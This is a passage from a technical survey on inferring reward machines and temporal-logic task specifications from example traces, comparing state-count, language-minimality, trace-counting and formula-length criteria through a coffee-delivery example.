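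Topper and colleagues also give the prior more weight. Their model of the expert produces such extreme likelihoods that the prior would hardly matter, so they raise the likelihood, but not the prior, to the power 1/*T*. In their coffee experiment the final *T* is 300, so evidence of e^300 to 1 counts as e to 1. The agent trained on the inferred machine earned an average reward of 0.68, compared with 0.55 for the deliberately imperfect expert. This shows the method can work, but the resulting probabilities do not represent anyone's actual degree of belief.

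Defenders of explicit priors can reply that a fewest-states rule is also a prior, and an extreme one. If each extra state makes a size 100 times less probable, three states have a probability of 98 per cent on the coffee sample. As the factor grows without limit, this probability approaches 100 per cent, and in the limit the learner accepts only the fewest states. The intended machine, which has four, then has zero probability until a trace rules out every smaller one. Defenders can therefore argue that anyone who objects to a factor of 100 as arbitrary should object more strongly to the fewest-states rule, which makes the factor infinite.

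I find this reply convincing as a defence of writing the prior down, but it doesn't show that a particular prior is right. An explicit prior does let researchers test how much their choice matters. When Murjani and Patel varied the strength of their prior on observation probabilities tenfold, the evidence ratio favouring the true model in the T-maze fell from about 10^35:1 to 10^24:1, which is still decisive.

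This reassurance holds only where the data bear on the question. Murjani and Patel prove that if two models give the same probability to everything that can happen under the agent's current behaviour, the odds between them stay at their prior value. This can happen even if the agent visits every state of the machine. In the T-maze, an agent that always waits reaches both states that store the cue, but never takes the one action that would show whether the memory matters.

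The same holds for the coffee task in a building without plants. Under the prior of Topper and colleagues, the machine that ignores plants is nine times as probable as the intended one, both at the start and after a million deliveries.

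## Choosing the most restrictive machine that fits

Deliveries in a building without plants can't show whether plants matter, but an engineer can still adopt the policy that the machine should accept no more than the successful traces require. After a million plant-free deliveries, a learner that follows this policy with a limit of four states would produce a machine that rejects every trace containing *d*. This includes *cod*, in which the agent tramples a plant after delivering the coffee, even though the intended task allows that.

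### The subset principle

The policy comes from research on how people learn languages. In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked what a learner could infer from correct sentences alone. In his model, the learner sees a language's sentences one at a time, in any order, and eventually sees every one. The learner may revise its guess after each sentence, and it succeeds if its guesses settle permanently on the right language.

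If a guess is too narrow, some later example will fall outside it and expose the mistake. If a guess covers the whole language and more besides, every later example will fit it. The subset principle therefore tells the learner to guess a smallest language that contains the examples so far, where one language is smaller than another if it is a proper subset of it. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, trace the principle to Robert Berwick and Kenneth Wexler. (A learner that scores guesses by code length has another way out, as "Counting bits instead of states" showed for DFAs and Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013), in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*, argue for natural language.)

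Lange and colleagues remark that the principle is "easier said than done". The smallest regular language that contains a finite sample is the sample itself, so a learner that follows the principle and can guess any regular language would never generalise. Gold proved that no learner, whatever its strategy, can succeed on a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one, such as the regular languages. To succeed on the infinite language, the learner must settle on it after finitely many examples. But those examples also form a finite language, and if that were the true one, the learner would never discover its mistake.

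Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which classes avoid this problem. A telltale for a language *L* is a finite set *T* of its members such that no language in the class contains *T* and is a proper subset of *L*. Once the learner has seen *T*, it can guess *L* without overgeneralizing.

Among the tasks with at most four states, the intended coffee task has a telltale made up of the six successes with up to three events: *co*, *cco*, *oco*, *coc*, *coo* and *cod*. A four-state machine that accepts these six and nothing outside the intended task needs a dead state for traces that begin with *d*. The six traces then force all its other transitions to match those of the intended machine.

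Angluin also proved that a class is learnable from positive examples if each string belongs to only finitely many of its languages. DFAs with at most *n* states meet this condition because they define only finitely many languages. Limiting the number of states thus makes an impossible problem solvable. Restricting the shape of the machine can do the same, and Angluin published efficient algorithms for learning such machines in 1982. Berwick and Pilato (1987) used them in *Learning Syntax by Automata Induction* to learn parts of natural-language syntax from grammatical sentences.

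### The coffee task with one success

Avellaneda and Petrenko (2018), in *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples*, formulated this principle as a precise problem for automata. Given a set *P* of successful traces and a limit *n* on the number of states, the learner must find a language-minimal DFA. This is a DFA with at most *n* states that accepts every trace in *P*, where no other DFA meeting these two conditions accepts a proper subset of its traces. This definition measures simplicity by inclusion between languages and uses the state count only to limit the search.

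Suppose *P* contains only *co*. With four states, the only answer is the machine that accepts *co* and nothing else, because every other candidate accepts something more. With one state, the only machine that accepts *co* also accepts everything else.

With three states there are many answers. Three of them have a dead state and two live ones:

- *c\*o* accepts any number of coffees followed by one visit to the office. It accepts *o* alone.
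- *co\** accepts one coffee followed by any number of visits to the office. It accepts *c* alone.
- (*co*)*\** accepts any number of rounds of coffee and office. It accepts the empty trace.

None of these languages contains another, so we can't use inclusion to choose among them. All the generalisation comes from the state limit. Whether the learned automaton accepts extra coffees, extra office visits or extra rounds depends on which transition the learner turns into a loop to save a state.

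Adding the three rejected traces of the original coffee sample does not help. The trace *o* rules out the first machine, *c* the second and the empty trace the third, which leaves the 1,458 three-state machines counted earlier. Any machine with a smaller language would also have to fit the sample, so we need only compare these machines with one another, and 986 of them are language-minimal. One of the 986 ignores plants. It accepts when the agent enters the office with coffee, and any event after that sends it back to the start. It accepts *cdo*, a delivery on which the agent tramples a plant, so a "most restrictive" machine can still permit what the designer wanted to forbid.

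### Searching for a smaller language

Avellaneda and Petrenko's algorithm uses a SAT solver, as the learners for labelled traces do, but it makes up the rejected traces as it goes along. It keeps a current machine and a list of traces to reject, which is empty at first. The solver proposes a machine that has at most *n* states, accepts *P* and rejects everything on the list. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, spell out what can happen next in a version of the algorithm for temporal-logic formulas:

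- If the proposal accepts a strictly smaller set than the current machine, it replaces that machine. A trace that only the old machine accepted goes on the list.
- If both accept the same set, the algorithm discards the proposal.
- If the proposal accepts a trace that the current machine rejects, that trace goes on the list and the current machine stays.

The search ends when the solver finds no further machine. In the coffee task with three states, suppose the current machine is *c\*o* and the solver proposes *co\**. The algorithm puts *c* on the list and keeps *c\*o*. If the solver had found the two machines in the opposite order, the algorithm would have put *o* on the list and kept *co\**. The listed traces therefore depend on the order of the search and are not evidence about the task.

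Roy and colleagues object that many of these rounds leave the language no smaller than before. Their symbolic algorithm makes every round count. It begins with the one-state machine that accepts everything and writes a formula with four requirements for the next machine:

1. It is a valid DFA with at most *n* states.
2. It accepts every trace in *P*.
3. It rejects every trace that the current machine rejects.
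4. It also rejects some trace that the current machine accepts.

To enforce the third requirement, the formula tracks every pair of states that the two machines can reach on the same trace. For the fourth, it only has to cover traces of up to *n*² events, because two different machines of this size always differ on a trace that short. If the solver finds a machine, the algorithm repeats the process from that machine. If not, the current machine is language-minimal.

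On the coffee task with three states, a run could go from all traces to all traces without *d*, then to *c\*o*, and stop. From the middle step it could instead go to *co\** or (*co*)*\**. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that several answers can exist, but they look for one and leave finding all of them to future work.

The comparison of the two algorithms used samples from 28 random DFAs with 2 to 10 states, each sample containing 1,000 accepted words. On average, the symbolic algorithm needed only 14% as many rounds but took 9% longer, so its larger formulas cancelled out the time saved by running fewer rounds. The comparison did not report how often either algorithm recovered the original DFA.

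### Counting accepted traces

In *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, Bordais and Neider (2025) compare machines by the number of traces of up to 2*n* − 2 events that each accepts, rather than by inclusion. They look for the machine that accepts the fewest.

The length limit comes from a theorem that two DFAs with at most *n* states either accept the same language or differ on a trace of at most 2*n* − 2 events. So if one machine's language is a proper subset of another's, its count is lower, and a machine with the lowest possible count is always language-minimal. To compute the count, the program records how many traces of length *m* end in each state, then adds these numbers along the transitions to get the figures for length *m* + 1.

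Two machines can be compared by how many traces they accept, even when neither accepts every trace the other does. With three states, the count covers traces of up to four events. Both *c\*o* and *co\** accept four of these traces, while (*co*)*\** accepts three: the empty trace, *co* and *coco*. The machine that ignores plants accepts 17. The table gives the machine with the lowest count for each state limit when *co* is the only example.

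| State limit | Longest trace counted | Traces up to that length | Lowest count | Traces the chosen machine accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 events | 1 | 1 | all traces |
| 2 | 2 events | 13 | 3 | those that end in an odd number of *o*'s in a row |
| 3 | 4 events | 121 | 3 | (*co*)*\** |
| 4 | 6 events | 1,093 | 1 | *co* only |

Counting the short traces each machine accepts breaks the tie at three states, but nothing about the task supports the result. After seeing one delivery, the learner concludes that an agent that does nothing has also succeeded, because the machine that accepts inaction allows one fewer short trace than the others.

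Bordais and Neider also used this number to prove the first complexity result for this kind of learning. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether some DFA with at most *n* states accepts all of *P* and no more than *k* traces of up to 2*n* − 2 events. The problem is in NP because a program can check a proposed machine quickly. To show that it is NP-hard, they translated a variant of the satisfiability problem into a set of positive traces. A machine accepts too many traces if it merges states it should keep apart, and has too many states if it merges too little. Only a solution to the satisfiability problem gives a machine that stays within both limits.

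Because the decision problem is in NP, a binary search on *k* finds the lowest count with few calls to a SAT solver. For the coffee task with four states, 11 calls cover all 1,093 possible values. The number of calls grows only polynomially with *n*, whereas the best known bound for the symbolic algorithm is exponential. The hardness result applies to finding the lowest count, and finding an arbitrary language-minimal machine may be easier.

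Bordais and Neider reused the 28 samples and searched for the lowest count with integer linear programming, which minimises a quantity subject to linear constraints. In the experiments, this search was far slower than the older symbolic algorithm, which never needed more than about 20 rounds despite its exponential bound.

Counting was more useful for finding a starting point. A quick heuristic generates random machines, changes one transition at a time to lower the count, and passes the best result to the symbolic algorithm. On the ten hardest cases, the combination was clearly faster in three. In two others, the symbolic stage became much faster, but the heuristic's running time offset much of the gain. The remaining five did not improve, and one of them got worse.

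### Harmless variations and the choice of limit

A restrictive learner rejects harmless variations. The four-state machine learned from *co* rejects *cco* and *oco*, so an agent that trains on it would earn nothing for an episode in which it passes the coffee machine twice. Positive examples can correct this mistake, because once the learner is shown *cco*, its machine has to accept it. The six traces of the telltale are enough to make the intended machine language-minimal among machines with up to four states. But somebody has to supply an example of each kind of variation, and a robot with two demonstrations will not have them.

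A harder objection is that the result depends on a limit on the number of states, which the user has to choose. With the same six traces, a limit of seven states lets the learner memorise them, so the most restrictive machine accepts only those six. Too low a limit removes requirements. In the building without plants, a limit of four states gives a machine that forbids plants and requires coffee. With three states, one of the language-minimal machines still forbids plants but accepts any visit to the office, with or without coffee, because it uses one state to forbid plants and has too few left to record the coffee.

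Avellaneda and Petrenko fairly describe the limit as a control on how closely the machine approximates the data, but this doesn't tell an engineer where to set it. Gold's theorem gives a stronger reason for having a limit, because it shows that a learner needs some restriction on the class. Any fixed limit at least as large as the intended machine also works eventually. The examples eventually rule out every machine that rejects some success, and the remaining machines all accept at least the intended language, so the intended machine is the only language-minimal one left. A generous limit is therefore safe in the long run but requires more examples.

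Angluin's 1982 algorithms avoid the limit by restricting the machine's shape. In the simplest version, the machine has one accepting state and must remain deterministic when run backwards, leaving aside the dead state. From *co* alone, the algorithm returns *co*. If it then sees *cco*, it merges the two end states. The states reached by *c* and *cc* now both lead to the same state on *o*, so it merges them, and the same rule then merges them with the start state. The result is *c\*o*. The second example caused this generalisation, which is easier to defend than generalising because of a shortage of states. But the user now has to make an assumption about the machine's structure instead of its size, and the intended coffee task doesn't satisfy it, because the success state and the "has coffee" state both lead to the success state on *o*.

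If the limit is high enough, a language-minimal machine never accepts everything the intended machine accepts plus other traces, but it can still reject some successes and accept some failures. For example, another four-state machine also fits the six telltale traces. It starts in an accepting state, so it accepts an agent that does nothing, and the event after each delivery returns it to that state. It accepts 106 traces of up to six events, compared with 261 for the intended machine, so the counting rule would not choose the intended machine. Adding the success *cocc* would rule out the other machine, because that machine stops accepting once the agent fetches more coffee.

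Roy and colleagues found errors of this kind in tests on 12 common temporal-logic patterns, with 10,000 positive examples of each. Their faster algorithm learned a formula at least as strict as the true pattern in only five cases. In the other seven, the formula accepted some sequence that the true pattern rejects. This may be partly because the algorithm took a shortcut, comparing formulas only on sequences of up to eight steps, and so could not guarantee a minimal result. The slower algorithm, which did not use this shortcut, learned a formula at least as strict as the true pattern in three of the 12 cases.

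## Whether the smallest machine is a lenient one

Restrictive rules appeal to people who suspect that the fewest-states rule is too lenient, because a learner that saves states may drop requirements and permit what the designer wanted to forbid. On the coffee sample, all 1,458 of the smallest machines are lenient in this way, since each accepts some trace that begins with a trampled plant. But only 36 of them accept every success of the intended task. The other 1,422 are also too strict, including 810 that reject *cco*, a delivery in which the agent visits the coffee machine twice.

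### Samples with only one label

The smallest machine can be completely lenient or completely strict, depending on the sample. Radu (2025), in *A theoretical analysis of optimal and heuristic methods for DFA learning*, proves that if every trace in the sample has the same label, the smallest consistent DFA has one state. A one-state machine gives every trace the same label, so it can fit such a sample, and no machine has fewer states. It accepts everything if the sample contains only successes and rejects everything if the sample contains only failures, however many traces it contains. To learn any other task, a fewest-states learner needs at least one trace of each kind.

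Reward machines have a similar limiting case. The search of Xu and colleagues starts with one state, and until the agent earns a reward, a one-state machine that never gives one fits all its traces. This is the strictest possible reading of the task. If no trace contains a trampled plant, a one-state machine that rewards trampling fits too, so the result also depends on how the solver fills in unseen events. The first delivery can then lead the learner to the opposite extreme, a machine that rewards every visit to the office.

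### What a prohibition costs

If a task includes irreversible failure, some traces have no successful continuation. These traces are all Myhill-Nerode equivalent, so a single dead state covers them. The first prohibition therefore adds one state to a DFA that had no dead state, and later ones may add none. If the designer also forbids breaking a vase before the delivery, the machine can send that event to the same dead state and still have four states.

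None of the three states that the coffee sample requires can double as the dead state, so a dead state needs a fourth, and the learner does not add one while three states still fit the sample. A dead state appeared late in the DISS experiment for the same reason.

A reward machine may not need this extra state for the prohibition, since failure can share the final state with success. But if every episode ends at the delivery, no trace continues past it. A machine that ignores plants then needs only two states, and the prohibition again requires an extra one.

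### Explaining a failure away

Suppose the agent tramples a plant, fetches coffee and reaches the office, and the learner receives *dco* as a rejected trace. Of the 1,458 three-state machines, 540 still fit, so the smallest machine does not need an extra dead state.

If success is final, six machines remain, and they all reject *dco*, the single example of failure, in the same way. Trampling a plant at the start leads to "has coffee", and fetching coffee in that state leads back to the start, from which *o* does not lead to success. This gives *dco* the right label, but trampling a plant at the start now counts as fetching coffee. The machines are therefore lenient about plants and accept *do*, in which the agent tramples a plant and walks into the office with nothing. They are also strict about coffee and reject *cco*, because a second coffee cancels the first.

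Two more rejected traces, *d* and *do*, rule this out:

1. Because *d* is a failure, trampling at the start cannot lead to the accepting state.
2. Because *do* is a failure, it cannot lead to "has coffee", from which *o* leads to success.
3. Because *dco* is a failure, it cannot lead back to the start, from which *co* leads to success.

No three-state machine fits all seven traces, so the learner adds a fourth state, which need not be a dead state. Trampling a plant at the start is irreversible in only 3,072 of the 101,376 four-state tasks that fit, or one in 33. In others, the agent can make up for it by fetching coffee twice. The sample also has no trace in which the agent tramples a plant after getting coffee, so that transition can still lead to any of the four states, and in a quarter of the fitting tasks it leads to success.

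Adding a success can also make the smallest machine less lenient, as adding failures does. Suppose success is final and the learner also knows that *cco* is a success. The six machines that relied on a second coffee cancelling the first no longer fit, and *dco* alone is then enough to force a fourth state. Examples of harmless variations help the learner recognise harm because they limit how it can reuse its existing states.

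By contrast, a hundred episodes that stop at the plant add very little. They all give the trace *d*, and rejecting it leaves 972 of the three-state machines. A plain "reject" on *d* means only that the agent has not succeeded yet, which is equally true of *c*.

### Swapping acceptance and rejection

State counts have no built-in bias towards acceptance, although these examples might suggest one. If we swap a machine's accepting and rejecting states, it gives the opposite answer on every trace and stays the same size. So whenever a machine makes a lenient mistake on one sample, a machine of the same size makes a strict mistake on the sample with all labels reversed.

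Exactly half of all tasks of a given size therefore accept any particular trace. For example, 20,964 of the 41,928 three-state tasks over three events accept *d*. Preferring three states to four gives the learner no information about plants until it has some data.

The reversed coffee sample accepts the empty trace, *c* and *o*, and rejects *co*, so we can read it as the rule "never take coffee into the office". Again 1,458 three-state machines fit, but 54 of them now have a dead state, because reversing the labels turns a permanent accepting state into a dead one. A task that consists only of a prohibition can therefore have a dead state without needing an extra state. The intended coffee task needs more states because it has both a permanent success and a permanent failure.

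The symmetry holds only for complete machines. Radu draws a two-state machine for the language that contains only the string *a*, and sends all missing transitions to a rejecting sink that does not count towards the size. The opposite language, which contains every string except *a*, needs three states under that convention because its sink has to accept and is therefore counted. Leaving rejecting sinks out of the count thus favours strict readings.

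### Rare violations and common ones

Minimising the state count favours machines that draw fewer distinctions. Each state stands for a group of histories that the machine treats alike, so removing a state means merging two groups. If the sample contains many successes and hardly any violations, merging usually extends success to cases that should fail, but it can also extend failure to cases that should succeed if failures dominate.

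Parac and colleagues observed the second pattern in their 2026 experiments. An agent that moves at random around the office floor steps on a decoration more often than it delivers coffee, so most of its finished episodes are dead ends. When all examples had equal weight, the first reward machine contained only the rule about avoiding decorations and had no path to success. This is clear evidence that a preference for compact machines can produce one that keeps the prohibition but omits the goal. It is not a direct test of the fewest-states rule, because their learner does not count states.

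They corrected the imbalance by weighting each example by one over the number of examples in its class, so that goals, dead ends and incomplete traces had the same total weight. Training became faster and more stable. The version that weighted every example equally also improved eventually, because an agent that had learned to avoid decorations produced a more informative mix of traces.

The imbalance can later reverse. A trained agent keeps to a few good routes and rarely meets a dead end, so a learner that tolerates noise may drop the rule. To prevent this, Parac and colleagues generate extra examples from the current machine by listing its paths to success and failure. This made learning substantially faster in a task that involved touching four coloured balls in order, with sensors that were right 80 per cent of the time. Learners that must fit every stored trace do not forget failures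 this way, but they still have to encounter them first.

### When the smaller machine is the stricter one

A different kind of task clearly shows how the smallest machine can be too strict. Suppose an agent has to collect coffee (*c*), mail (*m*) and keys (*k*). If the order is fixed, the machine only has to count completed errands, which takes four states. If any order will do, it has to track which errands are complete, which takes eight states, one for each subset of the three errands.

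Suppose the learner has seen only one order. Its sample has *cmk* as a positive example and the empty trace, *c*, *cm*, *k*, *ck* and *mk* as negative examples. Any machine that fits this sample needs at least four states, and the fixed-order machine has exactly four. The any-order machine also fits, but it has twice as many states, so a learner that minimizes states will not return it. The any-order machine accepts every trace the fixed-order machine accepts, plus others such as *mck*, so the smaller machine is the more restrictive one.

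An automaton needs *n* + 1 states to require *n* errands in a fixed order, but 2ⁿ states to allow them in any order. With ten errands, the counts are 11 and 1,024. A logical formula avoids this growth by listing the errands without tracking their order. If the designer meant any order, the learner needs many examples of other orders before the smallest machine that fits them expresses the task.

Alternative ways to reach a goal raise the same problem for learners that minimise rule length. Parac and colleagues describe a task in which the agent may visit either A or B. Each additional edge in the machine carries a penalty of 6, and a total penalty of 10 is divided among the examples. The learner is first given a visit to A and returns a machine that accepts only A. When it is then given a visit to B, the penalty for each example is 5. Leaving B unexplained adds a smaller penalty than adding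 an edge, so the learner keeps rejecting B even though it is a valid success. After further visits to B, it switches to a machine that accepts only B, and it may go on alternating between the two. Parac and colleagues think endless cycling is unlikely in practice because each switch takes exponentially more traces than the last.

In *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) measured how much worse an agent does with an overly strict machine. They built their machines from plans rather than learning them from traces. In one task, an agent in a grid world based on Minecraft has to build a bridge. It can combine wood and iron in a factory or wood and grass in a toolshed, and it can gather the two materials in either order. A machine that follows one fixed sequence needs four states, while their permissive machine, which allows every plan, has nine.

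Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy under the permissive machine is at least as good as the best policy under a machine for any single plan. In their experiments, they trained agents for 10 million steps on ten maps for each of three tasks, and the permissive machine gave higher rewards in all three. On one map, the agent had to fetch either gold or a gem. It took 60 steps with the permissive machine and 63 with a machine that required a rope bridge to the gold. It never learned to finish with a machine that required an iron bridge.

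However, agents with the permissive machine took longer to learn, especially in the gold-or-gem task, and the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of available actions. A strict machine that happens to encode a good plan may be better when training time is short. These experiments show how much an overly strict machine can hurt performance, but not how often a learner that minimizes the number of states chooses one.

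### Giving failure a place in the machine

One remedy is to treat every unseen transition as a failure. The RPNI-based heuristic of Xu and colleagues does something close to this by sending all transitions missing from the data to a sink with a fixed output. On the coffee sample, the heuristic merges the prefix tree down to two states and then adds the sink. If the sink gives no reward, the machine treats trampling plants as a failure, even though no trace contains it. It also treats a second visit to the coffee machine as an irreversible failure, since the sample contains no such visit either. Looping on unused transitions allows both, so neither default separates harm from harmless variation.

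The default sink may have contributed to one apparent success, in Xu and colleagues' driving task. The designed machine sends a car to a sink state if it stops at an intersection on a priority road or fails to stop for exactly one time unit on an ordinary road. In a typical run, the learned machine matched the designed one on every attainable trace, so it had captured the traffic rules from rewards alone. At every intersection, an exploring car has to choose whether to stop, which probably gave the learner many violations to learn from. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of the default sink.

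Better labels are more precise than a default. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues combine a built-in rejecting state with traces labelled as dead ends. In the coffee task, suppose success is final and the learner already has enough traces to determine what coffee and the office do: *co*, *cco* and *oco* as successes, and the empty trace, *c*, *o*, *cc* and *oo* as unfinished. Five further failures (*dco*, *dcco*, *doco*, *ddco* and *cdco*) are then enough to identify the intended machine with plain accept and reject labels, while two traces (*d* and *cd*) are enough with dead-end labels. The label "incomplete" also guards against the opposite mistake, because an unfinished trace cannot end in the rejecting state.

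Parac and colleagues assume that the learner always knows for certain whether an episode has ended in success, ended in failure or not ended, and suggest that a human supervisor could provide these labels. In their office environment, the episode ends when the agent hits a decoration. A real robot can trample a plant and carry on to the office, and its trace will look unfinished unless someone has decided that trampling a plant counts as failure. Bordais and Neider add that examples of undesirable behaviour can be hard to obtain from a black-box system and unrealistic to collect with self-driving cars.

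A program can also generate negative examples. In some buildings the only way to the office passes the coffee machine, so the learned machine omits the coffee requirement. For this case, Parac and colleagues point to a 2024 method by Hasanbeig and colleagues, which finds traces that the candidate machine accepts but the environment cannot produce, and adds them as negative examples. Rejecting the trace *o*, for example, restores the coffee requirement. But the user has to choose how long the generated traces may be, and an impossible trace does not always violate the task. If the coffee machine in such a building works only once a day, *cco* cannot occur there, and a machine that learned to reject it would be too strict in another building.

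The most direct remedy is to state the prohibition in advance. In the learning-theory example, the designer's rules make success final and make trampling a plant before success irreversible. Of the 256 four-state machines that obey these rules, only 12 fit the original coffee sample. All 12 forbid trampling before the delivery, so the learner needs no examples of it. They still differ on what a second coffee does and what happens if the agent enters the office too early.

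This works only if the designer has thought of the prohibition and worded it correctly. A blanket rule against trampling plants would also reject *cod*, which the intended task allows. Varricchione and colleagues' guarantee that their permissive machine leads to the best possible policy also requires an adequate description of the environment, meaning one that covers the events along some optimal route. If the description leaves out grass, the agent cannot earn its reward by building a rope bridge, even with the machine that allows every plan.

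## Whether simplicity survives a change of notation

A DFA needs eight states to track three errands that can be done in any order, but only four if the order is fixed, so a learner that minimises the number of states favours the fixed order. A logical formula can express either version in the same length. The preference for a fixed order therefore comes from the notation, and a learner that measured size by formula length would not have it.

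### Formulas and logical conditions

Linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, describes a task with a formula instead of a machine. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) build formulas from propositions such as *c*, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and a few temporal operators. X φ means that there is a next step and φ holds there. F φ means that φ holds now or later, and G φ means that it holds at every remaining step. φ U ψ means that ψ holds now or later and φ holds at every step before then. The intended coffee task is ¬*d* U (*c* ∧ (¬*d* U *o*)), which forbids trampling a plant before the coffee or between the coffee and the office. Roy and Huang measure a formula's size by counting the nodes in its syntax tree, with a negated proposition as a single node, so this formula has size seven. The formula for the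 task that ignores plants, F(*c* ∧ F *o*), has size five.

A symbolic automaton keeps the states but puts a logical condition on each transition, such as "coffee and no plant". When several of *p* propositions can be true on the same step, there are 2^p possible events, and an ordinary DFA needs a transition from every state for each of them. A symbolic automaton needs only enough conditions to cover them all without overlap, so a natural measure of its size is the total number of literals (propositions or their negations) in those conditions. The number of rules in ISA, the method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, is a measure of this kind.

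### Two learners and one sample

Several learners look for the smallest formula. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018), Daniel Neider and Ivan Gavran use a SAT solver to find a formula of minimal size that is consistent with a given sample. They prefer small formulas because people probably understand them more easily. They note that several formulas with different meanings may tie for the smallest size, and they leave the choice among them open. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) defines the problem in the same way for finite traces.

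A fair comparison between a formula learner and a DFA learner would use the same traces for both. Roy and colleagues built both kinds of learner but tested them on different data. The coffee sample is small enough to make the comparison by hand.

No formula with one node fits the four labelled traces, and exactly three with two nodes do: X *o*, X ¬*c* and X ¬*d*. X *o* requires the second event to be a visit to the office, X ¬*c* requires it not to be coffee, and X ¬*d* requires it not to be a trampled plant. Each of these tasks takes four states as a DFA, because the DFA has to count to the second event and then permanently record whether that event met the requirement. A learner that minimises the number of states would never return any of them, since three states are enough to fit this sample.

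The shortest formula for any of the 1,458 three-state machines has three nodes. One example is X F *o*, which requires an office visit at any point after the first event but no coffee. X *o*, which also requires no coffee, has two nodes but needs four states, so X F *o* is simpler by state count and X *o* is simpler by formula length.

### Orders and parity

The gap grows quickly with the size of the task. The table compares four tasks, with each formula written in the most direct way.

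| Task | DFA states | Formula nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten errands in any order | 1,024 | 29 |
| Ten errands in a fixed order, early visits ignored | 11 | 29 |
| Ten errands in a fixed order, an early visit is a failure | 12 | 38 |
| An even number of *a*'s | 2 | no formula exists |

For *k* errands in any order, the formula joins F *p*₁, F *p*₂ and so on with "and", and has 3*k* − 1 nodes. Nesting the same parts, as in F(*p*₁ ∧ F(*p*₂ ∧ …)), fixes the order without making the formula longer. If a visit out of order is a failure, the formula also needs clauses such as ¬*p*₂ U *p*₁. The strictest version is therefore far simpler than the most permissive one by state count, but more complex by formula length.

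Counters also shrink the machine. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) lets a reward machine read a number, such as how many boxes the agent has yet to collect. In the paper's delivery task, this machine has two states before completion, however many boxes there are. An agent cannot learn directly from the small machine, because one state stands for many stages of the task and the agent would keep overwriting what it had learned. Levina and colleagues therefore expand the machine before training. This is a good argument for counting states when measuring how much an agent has to learn, but it doesn't help determine which task the designer probably meant.

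The last row of the table shows a difference in what the notations can express at all. In *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic*, Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert (2022) prove a version of a theorem by Pierre Wolper. If the temporal operators in a formula are nested at most *n* deep, the formula has the same truth value on every trace that consists of more than *n* *a*'s and nothing else. So no formula can be true on all such traces of even length and false on all those of odd length. LTLf can express exactly the tasks whose smallest DFA is counter-free, meaning that no sequence of events returns the machine to a state only after several repetitions.

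Restricting the learner to LTLf formulas rules out some of the odd machines that a fewest-states learner can return, including the six that account for the failure *dco* by letting a second coffee cancel the first. Those machines count coffees in pairs, which no LTLf formula can express. A formula learner would avoid that mistake but make another, because the formula X *o* still fits.

### Complicated conditions on a single transition

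A state count doesn't measure how complicated each transition is. Suppose a room has five lamps, and the agent succeeds as soon as a given condition on the lamps holds. There are 32 possible events and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible conditions. Every condition gives a DFA with two states, except the two trivial ones, which always or never hold. The table code does not distinguish the two-state DFAs either, because it lists all 32 events for each state and so always takes 66 bits.

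A symbolic code does separate the two lamp tasks. "The first two lamps are on" takes two literals, while "an odd number of lamps are on", written as a list of alternatives, takes 16 combinations of five literals, or 80 in all. The intended coffee machine needs only four literals, one for each transition that changes its state. The odd-lamps task is therefore simpler than the coffee task when we count states (two against four), but the coffee task is simpler when we count literals (four against 80).

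The search space shrinks too. *FORM* (2025) gives a formula for the number of literals a learner of such reward machines must consider. With four states and at most one edge from any state to another, the number is 36 for three propositions and 120 for ten, while the number of events rises from 8 to 1,024.

But the literal count depends on which connectives the notation allows. If it includes "exclusive or", the odd-lamps condition can be written using each lamp once, which takes five literals instead of 80. *Boolean Basis and Succinctness of Modal Logic and Computation Tree Logic* (2026) proves that adding "if and only if" to CTL, a temporal logic in which time can branch, makes some formulas exponentially shorter, and so does counting a repeated subformula only once.

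Researchers on LTLf differ on the second point. Roy and colleagues count distinct subformulas, while Roy and Huang count every node in the tree. The formula (*a* U X *b*) ∨ X *b* has size 5 by the first method and 7 by the second, while ¬*a* U (*b* ∧ F *c*) has size 7 by the first and 6 by the second. Which formula is simpler therefore depends on the counting method, even within the same logic.

### Several small machines instead of one

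As a compromise, Lauffer and colleagues used DISS with several small DFAs that must all accept. In one of their examples, one event has to come before a second, and a third before a fourth. A machine for one ordering needs three states: neither step done, the first done, and both done. A single machine for both orderings has to track every combination, which takes 3 × 3 = 9 states, the number they report. With five such orderings, the separate machines have 15 states in total and the single machine has 243.

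In Lauffer and colleagues' method, the user chooses how many machines to learn, and the algorithm searches for every solution that no other solution dominates. One solution dominates another if none of its machines is larger and at least one is smaller. In *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples*, Meng, An and colleagues (2025) add an order that does not fix the number of machines. It minimises the total number of states and breaks ties in favour of a more even division, measured by entropy. With six states, their algorithm first tries three machines of two states, then two machines of three states, then one of two and one of four, then a single machine of six. They suggest that an even division may generalise better, but their experiments measure only running time and state counts, which do not test this.

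The two orders disagree on the coffee sample. If the user asks for two machines, one undominated solution is a pair of two-state machines, one that waits for coffee and one that waits for a visit to the office. Together they accept *oc*, in which the agent enters the office and then gets coffee. The order of Meng and colleagues instead selects a single three-state machine, because the pair has four states in total.

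Meng and colleagues also made the search much faster. Earlier encodings gave the SAT solver the sample's whole prefix tree. The new method merges equivalent nodes but keeps a separate node for every rejected trace, since different machines may reject different traces. When searching for six machines on 1,090 benchmarks with four events, it solved all but one, while the older encoding solved 72.

Splitting a task into smaller machines does not always help. Every DFA with three or fewer states that accepts all the successes of the intended coffee task also accepts *ocdco*, in which the agent tramples a plant between two coffees. So no set of these smaller machines can express the task exactly, and the task's prohibition still requires a four-state machine.

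### How large the gaps can become

Boker and colleagues summarise the worst-case growth in size when one notation is translated into another. A nondeterministic automaton, which may have several next states for the same event and accepts if any path succeeds, can be exponentially larger than the formula. A DFA can be double-exponentially larger, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. In the other direction, a known translation turns a counter-free DFA into a formula at most double-exponentially longer, but nobody has shown that the formula has to be that long. For the related problem on infinite traces, they knew of no lower bound above linear in 2022.

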